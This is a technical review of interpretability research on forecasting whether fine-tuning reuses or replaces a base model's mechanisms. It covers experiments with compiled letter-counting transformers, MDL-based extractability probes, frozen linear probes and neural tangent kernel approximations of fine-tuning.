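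The old ability came back about as fast after a harsher kind of fine-tuning, which trained the model to give the count of *b* whenever it was asked for *a*. In another variant, the pretraining data had three different tokens that all meant "count". One appeared with every letter, while the other two appeared only with *a*. After fine-tuning on *b* with the shared token, the model could no longer count *a* when that token was in the prompt. If *b* had been common enough in pretraining, the model still counted *a* perfectly with either of the other tokens, so fine-tuning had changed when the model used its counter but left the counter in place.

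Finally, they tried a more realistic model, a 91-million-parameter model that writes children's stories on request. It had learned to include features such as a plot twist, and they fine-tuned it to stop writing twists. In some runs they only removed stories with twists from the data. In others they also took stories without twists and added an instruction to include one, which teaches the model to ignore the request. They then trained these models on twists again, along with a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining.

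| | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to ignore the request | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The table gives the share of stories that contained a twist, according to a classifier that was right 92% of the time. The fine-tuned model starts with the same share as the control and has a higher one within 30 steps. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories, so the differences between the models could be partly due to chance. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models' loss fell to a level that the control never reached.

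### What anyone could have known beforehand

The outcomes of the counting experiments depended largely on three conditions set before fine-tuning began: how much the base model had been trained on the new task, how reliably the shortcut worked in the training data, and the learning rate.

The learning rate and the strength of the coincidence also interact. In grammar-trained models with the low prior, pruning revealed a wrapper at every strength of the coincidence when the learning rate was lowest. At the highest learning rate tested, pruning revealed one only when the coincidence was perfect. A small learning rate seems to favour the solution closest to the existing weights, even if that solution fails on half of the training strings.

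The computation itself clearly changed in only one part of the study. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled counter at a learning rate of 0.1, without a perfect coincidence, its attention to *a* broke down and it learned to count *b* in another way. Reverse fine-tuning at a small learning rate did not restore the old counter. When they fine-tuned at 0.01, again without the coincidence, the model attended to both letters, and reverse fine-tuning restored its old ability even at a rate of 0.0001. This is strong evidence that the old counter survived, because the same model could not learn to count *b* at ten times that rate.

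The learning rate alone may not predict whether fine-tuning reuses or replaces a mechanism, because the same rate can affect models differently. The other compiled model sorts the letters in a string and reads off the fifth largest, and it was fine-tuned to read off a different one. Without a planted shortcut, its accuracy on the new task was 91% at a learning rate of 0.0001, 29% at 0.001, 53% at 0.01 and 99% at 0.1. At the lowest rate, the model kept its sorting step and changed only the reading step. Higher rates distorted the sorting, and at 0.1 the model presumably found another solution. The lowest rate was enough for reuse here, whereas the letter counter learned almost nothing useful at that rate. In the grammar-trained counters, the old ability returned even after fine-tuning at the highest rate.

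Jain and colleagues reached these conclusions after training. They did not make a forecast, hold out tasks to test one, or compare their explanation with a baseline. Their account also depends on whether the base model has a "strongly relevant" capability, meaning one that a small change could turn into a correct solution for every input, not just the training data. A forecaster would have to measure that in the base model. Measures of extractability, which the next section covers, are one attempt to do so.

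Their experiments provide more evidence about wrappers and survival than about the difference between reuse and replacement. When a fine-tuned model counted *b* correctly on every string, they did not test whether its answer still depended on the old counting step.

### Same accuracy, different circuits

A base model's training history can matter even when it doesn't show in the model's test scores. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last letter of a string, depending on examples in the prompt. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout training, while others began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even mix. All 100 models trained on the changing mix learned to do both tasks on new strings, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on the even mix. The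 researchers compared only the models that learned both tasks.

The evenly trained models used the attention heads in the second layer for both tasks. Replacing the output of these heads with its average cut accuracy to 52% on copying the first letter and 43% on copying the last. In the other models, the same intervention cut accuracy to 2% on copying the first letter but left it at 99% on copying the last, because those models mainly used an MLP to copy the last letter.

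Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. The evenly trained models also started refusing the task they were supposed to keep, while the models with separate circuits mostly did not. Activation patching showed that refusal reused the components that had mattered most for the original tasks. The amount of unwanted refusal correlated with how separate the circuits were, including in the rare evenly trained models that had developed separate ones.

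A researcher can measure that separation before fine-tuning, so it could become a diagnostic. So far the evidence is only a correlation with a behavioural side effect, found after the runs. All of the models seem to have reused their old circuits for refusal, so the measure has not been tested on a case of replacement.

Conditions known in advance can also determine which mechanism a model first develops. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that the diversity of the training data determined whether a small transformer memorised its training examples or generalised, using different circuits for each.

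### How such models could test a forecast

These models would allow a proper test of the diagnostics in the rest of this report. A researcher would build many base models, vary the fine-tuning conditions, and record each diagnostic's prediction before fine-tuning. Combining 20 tasks, three priors, four strengths of coincidence and three learning rates would give 720 different runs, or 3,600 with five random seeds each. That many runs is practical when a model has only a few million parameters.

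Enough suitable tasks already exist. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, provide 86 small transformers with known circuits and more natural weights than compiled models have. They made nearly all of these by training a new transformer to copy a compiled model's computation as well as its answers. During training, they run the new model on one input while swapping in a component's activation from another input, and train it to respond as the compiled model would. They also swap activations in components outside the intended circuit and penalise any effect on the answer. Without this penalty, those components ended up doing part of the computation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of what 163 components do in 84 such circuits.

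Anyone developing a diagnostic would have to hold out some tasks, as the difference between counting and sorting shows. Variants of the same program should also stay on the same side of the split. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) does this in a benchmark for finding circuits, with 25 cases for development and 16 held out.

The diagnostics should receive the base model and the fine-tuning data, but not the pretraining mix, since outsiders rarely know it for a real model. One baseline would always predict reuse. A second would take the prior, the strength of the coincidence and the learning rate as inputs, and predict the most common outcome for that combination in the development tasks. A diagnostic that predicted almost as well as the second baseline without access to the prior would already be useful.

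The mechanism is known for certain only in the base model, so to measure the outcome after fine-tuning, the researcher has to find out what the old components now do. In the letter counter, activation patching would show this. The researcher would run the fine-tuned model on a string with one *a* and two *b*s, but replace the output of the old counting step with its output on a string with four *a*s and six *b*s.

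- If the model has reused its counter for *b*, it will answer 6.
- If it has a wrapper, the old counter supplies 4 and the model adds 1, so it will answer 5.
- If it has replaced the counter, the swap will have no effect and it will answer 2.

Repeating this on many pairs of strings would measure what share of the behaviour depends on the old counter. Both activations come from the same fine-tuned model, so the method would still work if training had changed how that model represents the count.

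The measurement needs checking on models where the answer is certain. Using the InterpBench method, a researcher could train one model that has to count *b* with the old components and another that has to count it with different ones. This would also guarantee that the test includes some cases of replacement. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) similarly uses two compiled programs that both detect an *a* followed by a *b*. They give the same output at all 98 positions tested but compute it differently. For each task, the paper's method ranked the correct internal variables above 500 random candidates. But at the components that produce the final output, random candidates did just as well, so a test applied too late in the network could miss the difference in mechanism.

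Comparing lists of edges would be less reliable for scoring forecasts, even when a model's mechanisms are known. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three circuit-finding methods on InterpBench, and 72% to 81% of their errors were true edges they missed. A forecast that correctly named one of those edges would count as wrong. Another option is to translate the whole fine-tuned model back into a readable program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) shows how to do this for GPT-2-style models under a simplifying assumption about one of their operations.

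Each diagnostic should give a probability p that the old mechanism will carry most of the new behaviour. Let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average squared error over N runs, and the skill compares it with a baseline:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

skill = 1 − Brier(diagnostic) / Brier(baseline)

If 80% of runs reuse the mechanism, a baseline that always predicts 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A diagnostic with a Brier score of 0.08 would have a skill of 0.5, and one with no information beyond the base rate would have a skill of 0. The researcher would report skill separately for each held-out task, because a good average could hide a complete failure on one kind of mechanism.

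Nobody appears to have tested such predictions on models whose mechanisms are known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists predicting the capabilities that arise in training or fine-tuning among the field's unsolved problems. Chen and colleagues have since scored forecasts of internal change in a natural language model, but the circuit they used as the correct answer is itself an estimate. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) also comes close. It describes two known mechanisms for tracking a changing state and finds that a model's pattern of errors early in training shows which one it will end up with. However, this prediction concerns models learning the task for the first time, and it can only be made after training has started.

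### Whether the results carry over to large models

There is good reason to doubt that results from a 3-million-parameter letter counter apply to modern language models. The letter counter can do only a handful of tasks, so fine-tuning has far fewer existing mechanisms to draw on than it would in a large model. Jain and colleagues think it unlikely that large-scale pretraining would leave a model with no capability relevant to a new task. If they are right, large models should usually behave like the small ones with a high prior, and replacement should be rarer than in these experiments. Large models also have many more partial shortcuts, which could make wrappers more common.

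The compiled models are the least realistic. Their sparse weights made training unstable, and the learning rates at which their mechanisms broke down probably do not apply to other models. The effect of practice in pretraining looks more general, because it appeared in models that had learned their mechanisms from data.

Two studies of real language models fit that pattern. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model to name the recipient in a sentence, a task for which it already had a working circuit. The circuit grew stronger and no new mechanism appeared, although some backup heads took on the job of the main ones. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* chose mathematical tasks that the model did poorly at first, and reports that new circuits emerged. These results are only weak support because the two studies used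 different tasks and measurements, and the second relies on a cutoff that can make small changes look like new edges.

Small artificial experiments have predicted the behaviour of much larger models on at least one other question. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) compared model designs in 64 pretraining runs at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The results largely matched predictions from earlier experiments on artificial tasks, which used models under 100 million parameters. Most of the differences between designs had not been visible in ordinary pretraining at 1.3 billion parameters on a tenth of the data or less. These predictions were about architecture, though, and a method that ranks architectures correctly could still be wrong about what fine-tuning does to a circuit.

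If a forecasting method were tested on small models, failure would be more informative than success. For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in a tiny model with one task is unlikely to find it in a large model with thousands. The same should hold for most methods of forecasting fine-tuning, but those that assume a very wide network could fail on small models and still work on large ones.

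It may also be possible to put known mechanisms into large models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained language model to reproduce the internal steps of a compiled program. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes exact circuits into pretrained weights without training. This required a new compiler because Tracr does not support the ways modern models normalise activations and encode positions. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes related projects that compile a processor into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A researcher could fine-tune one of these models on a task close to the compiled one and see whether the fine-tuned model used the circuit. However, an inserted circuit can be unusually isolated. *LM2* places its compiled network in extra layers, whereas a natural mechanism shares its components with many others. Fine-tuning might leave an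 isolated circuit alone only because it is harder to reach.

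## Probing the base model

When two features of the training data both predict the right answer, as the number of *b*s and the number of *a*s plus one did for the letter counters, a fine-tuned model could rely on either. One hypothesis is that it will tend to rely on whichever feature is easier to read from the base model. If so, researchers could forecast the outcome with little compute by training a probe for each feature before fine-tuning and predicting that the model will rely on the one that is easier to read.

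In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this hypothesis to explain a puzzling result from BERT, a 2018 language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet a tenth of the training examples with such overlap contradicted this rule, and probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations more than 90% of the time. Probe accuracy alone could not explain why the fine-tuned model relied on word overlap instead of who did what to whom, which the data favoured, so they needed a measure of how hard a feature is to read.

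### Measuring that effort in bits

The measure comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), which treats a probe as a way of compressing labels. A sender has a list of activations with their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The minimum description length (MDL) is the smallest number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.15 bits at 90%.

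The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the cost has to include the cost of learning one. In the version that is easiest to compute, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any probe and costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain:

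MDL = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A feature that takes many examples to learn adds more to the code length in the early blocks, even if the probe is accurate by the end.

An invented example has 800 sentences, each with two yes-or-no features: whether it contains the word "often" and whether its verb agrees with its subject.

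| Labels sent | Bits per label, "often" | Bits per label, agreement | Total, "often" | Total, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 10 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| All | | | 140 | 340 |

The agreement labels take 340 bits to encode and the "often" labels take 140, because the agreement probe learned almost nothing from its first hundred examples. Comparing only final accuracy would make the two features look equally readable, since by the last block both probes give the correct label a probability of about 97%.

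### Which of two features the model adopts

Lovering and colleagues call the feature that always gives the right label the target, t, and the feature that only tends to accompany it spurious, s. Relative extractability is the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), which is above 1 when the target is easier to read than the spurious feature. In the invented case, with "often" as the spurious feature, the ratio is 140/340, or 0.41. They also varied how many training examples had the spurious feature without the target. These counter-examples show that the shortcut fails, and the prediction is that a model needs fewer of them when the ratio is higher.

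The first experiment used a small recurrent network that classified strings of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which took slightly fewer bits to detect, the network made no errors on counter-examples once they made up 0.1% of its 200,000 training strings. The other targets took hundreds of times more bits. Detecting a repeated number at the start of a string took 176 kilobits, and detecting that the first and last numbers matched took 398, compared with about 0.4 for the 2. With the matching numbers as the target, the network still relied on the 2 even when a large share of the strings were counter-examples. The network had no pretraining, so this result concerns what is easy to learn with its architecture.

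The main experiment used 20 datasets of English sentences generated from simple grammars. The model had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The target was one of three rules, such as agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious features included sentence length, tense and the presence of certain words. Each dataset started with 2,000 examples, and the share of counter-examples ranged from 0% to 50%. For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest share at which the fine-tuned model became almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99). They then computed the rank correlation between that share and the ratio.

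| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

All five correlations have the predicted sign. In most cases the ratio was also a better predictor than the MDL of either feature alone, so the outcome depends on how easy each feature is to read relative to the other. When the target feature was much easier to read than the spurious one, models learned the target even from data with no counter-examples.

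The 20 datasets are all variations on three grammatical rules, so the evidence is thinner than their number suggests. Lovering and colleagues also calculated the correlations after the runs and did not use them to predict results on a new task. They point out that they had not shown that extractability causes a model to adopt a feature. Testing that would require making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and seeing whether the model then adopted it.

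### A probe that trains the whole model

Researchers normally train a probe on the activations of a frozen model. To measure a feature's MDL, Lovering and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole model to detect the feature, repeating this with growing amounts of data. Their correlations therefore do not show that a linear probe on a frozen model can predict the result of fine-tuning.

Their measurement also resembled the task it was supposed to predict. In the English experiments, they measured the target feature by training the model to separate sentences with both features from counter-examples, a distinction the full task also requires. This is closer to a small training run than to an inspection of the base model, and it would reflect how easily the weights change as well as what the activations already contain. It can still count as a forecast because it needs nothing from the finished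 model, but the forecaster has to know which shortcut to worry about and have examples where that shortcut fails.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

Developers also fine-tune models by reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own text and training favours whatever earns a high score. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested the hypothesis in this setting. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively if the prompt had the target feature and negatively if it did not. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations.

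| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Counter-examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Begins with "-" | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Contains "$", second if "#" is also there | Contains "#" | 1.33 | None |
| Contains "$", always first | Contains "#" | 1.58 | None |
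| Begins with "-" | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The order is exactly as predicted. The last column gives the share of counter-examples in the training data at which the model scored well on new ones.

The 50% in the top row may overstate what the model learned. With that many counter-examples, its score fell sharply on prompts with both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text every time. That policy scores well on counter-examples, where negative text is correct, without using the target. Results were also mixed on prompts with only the target, a combination that never appeared in training. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature. This makes sense if nobody would deploy such a model, but it leaves out some of the outcomes that a forecaster would face.

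How much a shortcut hurts performance also varies with newer training methods. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-based methods on data where a misleading cue held in either 10% or 90% of examples. The models often did worse at 90%, but not always. Differences in extractability might explain the exceptions, but the study did not measure it.

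### Probes that leave the model frozen

In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) used frozen activations to predict test scores after fine-tuning, rather than whether a mechanism would be reused. They tested five pretrained models and 20 copies that they had damaged to different degrees by training them on scrambled text. On each model they ran seven probes, for properties such as tense and the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, at each of 12 layers. A linear formula using three of these 84 results predicted the models' fine-tuned scores on six language tasks, with errors about 40% to 80% smaller than those of a formula given random numbers instead. Probing took 0.7 hours on a GPU and 1.3 hours on a CPU, while fine-tuning on the six tasks took about 30 GPU hours.

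Some of that improvement probably comes from the search for the best three results. Zhu and colleagues tried every combination, more than 95,000 for each task, while the baseline used random numbers with no such selection. Like other forecasts of performance, the formula cannot show which of two competing features a model will use.

Mehri and Schütze (October 2026) ran a much stronger test on current models in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took relations that a model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer a random new label, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model to give the label for some places, never mentioning continents, and tested it on others. A model that learns "crab" for Paris can get Munich right only by using something it already knows about the two cities.

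Before fine-tuning, they trained a linear probe to predict the continent from the frozen activations at the place's name. They set the probe's size and regularization in advance and trained it without the places held out for the final test. Across 70 relations, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and the fine-tuned model's accuracy on held-out places was 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

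The obvious alternative predictor, whether the base model can state the original fact, correlated with the outcome at only 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for this recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text. So a model can state a fact and still fail to build on it.

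Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so a model that failed on the held-out places had presumably memorized the pairs it saw. In effect, the probe predicted whether fine-tuning would build on old knowledge or store new associations separately, which is close to the distinction between reuse and replacement. The evidence is still behavioural, though the models' errors add a little to it. When the wrong answers were translated back into continents, 21.5% of them were among the probe's top three guesses, compared with 8.8% when the answers were shuffled. For the base model's own top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

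The probe may do so well partly because it learns almost the same task as the fine-tuned model. Renaming "Europe" to "crab" makes no difference to a linear classifier, and both learners train on the same places. This similarity is useful to a forecaster, because the probe takes less compute than fine-tuning and predicts its result. But it also means that the result applies most directly to fine-tuning that attaches new labels to groups the model already distinguishes. Unlike Lovering and colleagues, Mehri and Schütze did not set two features against each other.

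### Readable features that the model does not use

A model may not use what a probe can read, which is also an objection to forecasts based on probes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads whether a statement is true from Gemma-2-9B's activations when the prompt tells the model to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing those that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

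The gap is smaller when the researcher also considers how active each feature is. Features selected this way flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as the features most aligned with the probe. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from looking only at a probe's weights.

Small models trained on narrow tasks show the same gap. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read three variables from transformers trained on sequences of brackets. Only one of them, which bracket is currently waiting to be closed, mattered for the task, and removing the other two had almost no effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects. Patching some of the middle-layer activations changed the predicted count even though probes could recover little about the count from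 them.

Probes can also read a variable long before the model uses it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia models through pretraining and found that probes could read the variables he studied almost perfectly after 1,000 steps. But adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. This test is narrow because it changes activations along only one direction at one layer, so it could miss other ways the model uses the same information.

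None of this refutes the forecast, which is about what the model will use after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may start using a feature that does nothing in the base model. Preference training seems to work partly this way. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that probes for human preferences usually scored within 3 percentage points of each other on the pretrained and preference-tuned versions of a model. Most of the information the probes could read was therefore present before preference training, which is meant to make the model act on it.

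The objection does count against using probes to forecast mechanisms. If a probe can read a feature that doesn't affect the base model's output, the model may have no components that act on that feature, and fine-tuning would have to build them or redirect others. The backtracking feature in reasoning models may be an example. Someone could therefore correctly predict that the fine-tuned model will use an existing feature but wrongly predict that it will reuse an existing circuit.

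### Learning done by the probe

A probe is itself a trained model, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what was easy to extract from the activations. Voita and Titov showed this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech and another to predict a tag assigned to each word at random. On the lowest layer, the probe for random tags was more accurate, at 96.3% compared with 93.7%. But its minimum description length (MDL) was much greater, at 267 kilobits compared with 163, because the probe had to memorize the tags word by word. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's design, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in 8 of 10 settings, while MDL ranked them correctly in all 10.

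Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, go further and argue that a probe should measure ease of learning. Their method scores a representation together with the probe that suits it best, using a Bayesian measure that penalizes probes more complex than the data require. On 28 tasks, it never ranked random representations above pretrained ones, an error that ordinary probes had made. The best probe was sometimes nonlinear, so a poor score from a linear probe does not prove that a feature is hard to extract.

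Even with a penalty on complexity, a probe can find an easy feature that correlates with the intended one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests and compared them with a classifier that saw only the text. The probes were clearly better on prompts designed so that alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests. On another set, their advantage was sometimes very small, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Refusal training could use either actual harmfulness or sounding harmful, so someone relying on such a probe might predict that it will use "harmfulness" when the feature the probe found is partly "sounds harmful".

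### Features that change during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change the features that a probe measured in the base model. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured this in BERT as compression, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by their minimum description length (MDL) with one. Fine-tuning BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another made eight of nine general linguistic properties harder for a probe to extract. Compression for verb tense, for instance, fell from 3.05 to 2.38. Word overlap, the shortcut that had led BERT to wrong answers, became easier to extract, with compression rising from 1.9 to 3.2.

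They then tested methods that train a model to rely less on the shortcut. These models did better on sentences where the shortcut fails, but overlap was even easier to read from them, with compression as high as 4.9. A model may need to detect a shortcut to discount it. A feature can become easier to read after training even if the model doesn't rely on it more, so a researcher cannot confirm a forecast by probing the fine-tuned model again.

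Fine-tuning does not always change a feature enough to affect a probe much. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the developers' chat models and to reasoning models trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one) rose or fell by no more than 0.027 on the main test set. A linear probe responds only to changes along its own direction, so large shifts in other directions don't affect it. As with the truth probe that Du and colleagues tested, rotation does not necessarily mean that fine-tuning has replaced the feature.

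### Which feature wins, and what computes it

The evidence supports using extractability to predict which of several known features a fine-tuned model will rely on. For current models, it also supports using a frozen linear probe to predict whether new associations will generalize in ways that follow the model's existing patterns. Neither method accounts for training settings. A probe score for the letter counter would be the same at every learning rate, although the learning rate affected what the model learned.

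Neither forecast identifies the components that will produce the new behaviour. In the letter counter, the number of *b*s could be equally easy to read whether fine-tuning reuses the mechanism or replaces it. The studies in this section scored all their forecasts on behaviour, such as errors on counter-examples or accuracy on held-out places, and none checked whether the base model's circuit produced the new behaviour.

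A better forecast might combine a probe with an intervention on the base model. If a probe can easily read a feature and removing the feature damages a related behaviour, the base model already has components that act on it, which makes reuse more likely. If removing it changes nothing, the fine-tuned model may still use the feature, but at least part of the circuit would have to be new. Testing this would require taking both measurements before training and then disabling the old components in the fine-tuned model.

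## Treating fine-tuning as learning with a fixed kernel

A probe measures what the base model's activations contain, but not how training would change the weights. Gradients carry information about those changes, and researchers can compute them before training. One line of research uses them to approximate a whole fine-tuning run with a linear model. If the approximation were accurate, fine-tuning would only put the base model's existing features to new use, so a researcher could forecast reuse by showing that the approximation will hold for a planned run.

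### From gradients to a kernel

Let f(x; θ) be a single number that the model computes for an input x, such as its score for the word "great" minus its score for "terrible". Here θ stands for all the weights, and θ₀ for their values in the base model. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per weight, giving how much f would change if that weight rose slightly. For small changes in the weights, adding up these effects gives a first-order expansion:

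f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

A step of gradient descent on a training example x′ changes the weights by −ηχ∇f(x′; θ₀). The learning rate is η, and χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which is close to zero when the model already gives the right answer. Putting this step into the expansion shows what training on x′ does to the answer for x:

change in f(x) ≈ −ηχ K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

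K is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). Its value for two inputs is large when the model's outputs on them depend on the same weights in the same way, so training on one input shifts the output on the other in a similar way.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define kernel behaviour by two conditions. Linearization means that the first-order formula gives the change in the output accurately. Fixed features means that the gradients stay about the same as they were before training, so the same K applies at every step. If both hold, the steps simply add up:

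f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), summed over the training examples xᵢ

Training sets only the numbers αᵢ, and everything else comes from the base model. The fine-tuned model is then equivalent to a linear model, much like a probe, that takes the base model's gradients as inputs. Those gradients include the activations entering the last layer, because these are the gradient with respect to that layer's weights. If the gradients stay fixed, so do those activations, and training can reweight existing features but cannot build new ones. Researchers call this the kernel regime or the lazy regime. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a network's internal representations in this regime as essentially frozen, and contrasts it with a "rich" regime in which the kernel itself adapts to the task.

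### A model with two weights

The model f(x) = abx has two weights and multiplies its input by both. Its gradient is bx with respect to a and ax with respect to b, so the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′

Suppose a = b = 1 at the start, so the slope is 1 and the factor in the kernel is 2. Gradient descent then changes both weights equally. The last column shows a + b − 1, the slope that the first-order formula gives for the new weights.

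| Slope after training | a and b | Factor in the kernel | First-order slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.049 | 2.2 | 1.098 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

For the small change, the kernel grows by a tenth and the first-order formula is almost exact. For the large one, the kernel quadruples and the formula misses a third of the change. But the mechanism is the same in every row, since the model still multiplies its input by a and then by b. A large change in the kernel therefore doesn't show that training has replaced the mechanism.

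A fixed kernel can predict the right answers even when training has left the kernel regime. For example, fitting the starting kernel, 2xx′, to a single example of y = 4x gives a slope of exactly 4, the same as the trained model's, even though the trained model's own kernel has quadrupled.

### Fourteen language tasks

Tangent kernel theory began with infinitely wide networks that start from random weights. Malladi and colleagues extended it to pretrained models and tested it on RoBERTa-base, a text encoder with 125 million parameters. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label and repeated each experiment on five random samples of the data.

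The researchers compared two ways of fine-tuning. The standard way adds a new output layer for the task. The other adds a prompt that turns the task into filling in a blank, as the model did in pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, the model reads the review followed by "It was" and a blank, and the researchers compare its scores for "great" and "terrible".

The kernel matched fine-tuning much more closely with the prompt than with a new output layer. On film reviews with 64 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 89.7% and the kernel 89.2% with the prompt, compared with 85.6% and 77.7% with a new output layer. The prompt's wording also affected the gap. With 16 examples per label, the kernel was within a point of fine-tuning when the prompt was a sentence, but 10 points behind when it was a blank with no words around it.

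They called a task solved if the kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, and the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks. They then tested the fine-tuned model for kernel behaviour in two ways. First, they put its final weights into the first-order formula and checked whether the formula recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Second, they recomputed the kernel after training and checked whether its entries had changed by less than 2.0 on average, relative to their original size. Eight tasks consistently passed all three tests.

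The table gives accuracy with prompts, 64 examples per label and plain gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel | Kernel behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 89.7 | 89.2 | Yes |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 94.3 | 93.7 | Yes |
| Topic of a news story | 86.8 | 85.6 | Not with Adam |
| Whether a phrase is positive | 84.8 | 81.2 | No |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 72.8 | 67.3 | No |
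| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 | No |
| Type of question | 93.2 | 77.8 | No |

Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, and the last one is lenient because a kernel entry could nearly triple and still pass. The two-weight model would therefore pass at a slope of 2.9. The average change was 0.66 on film reviews, well below the threshold, and 9.6 on question types.

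High kernel accuracy does not guarantee that the kernel fully describes fine-tuning, as the task of matching sentences to questions shows. The kernel reached 92% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which counts as solving the task, so the base model's gradients contained enough information for it. But on all five samples of the data, the first-order formula recovered less than half of the improvement, so fine-tuning also did something that the kernel does not describe.

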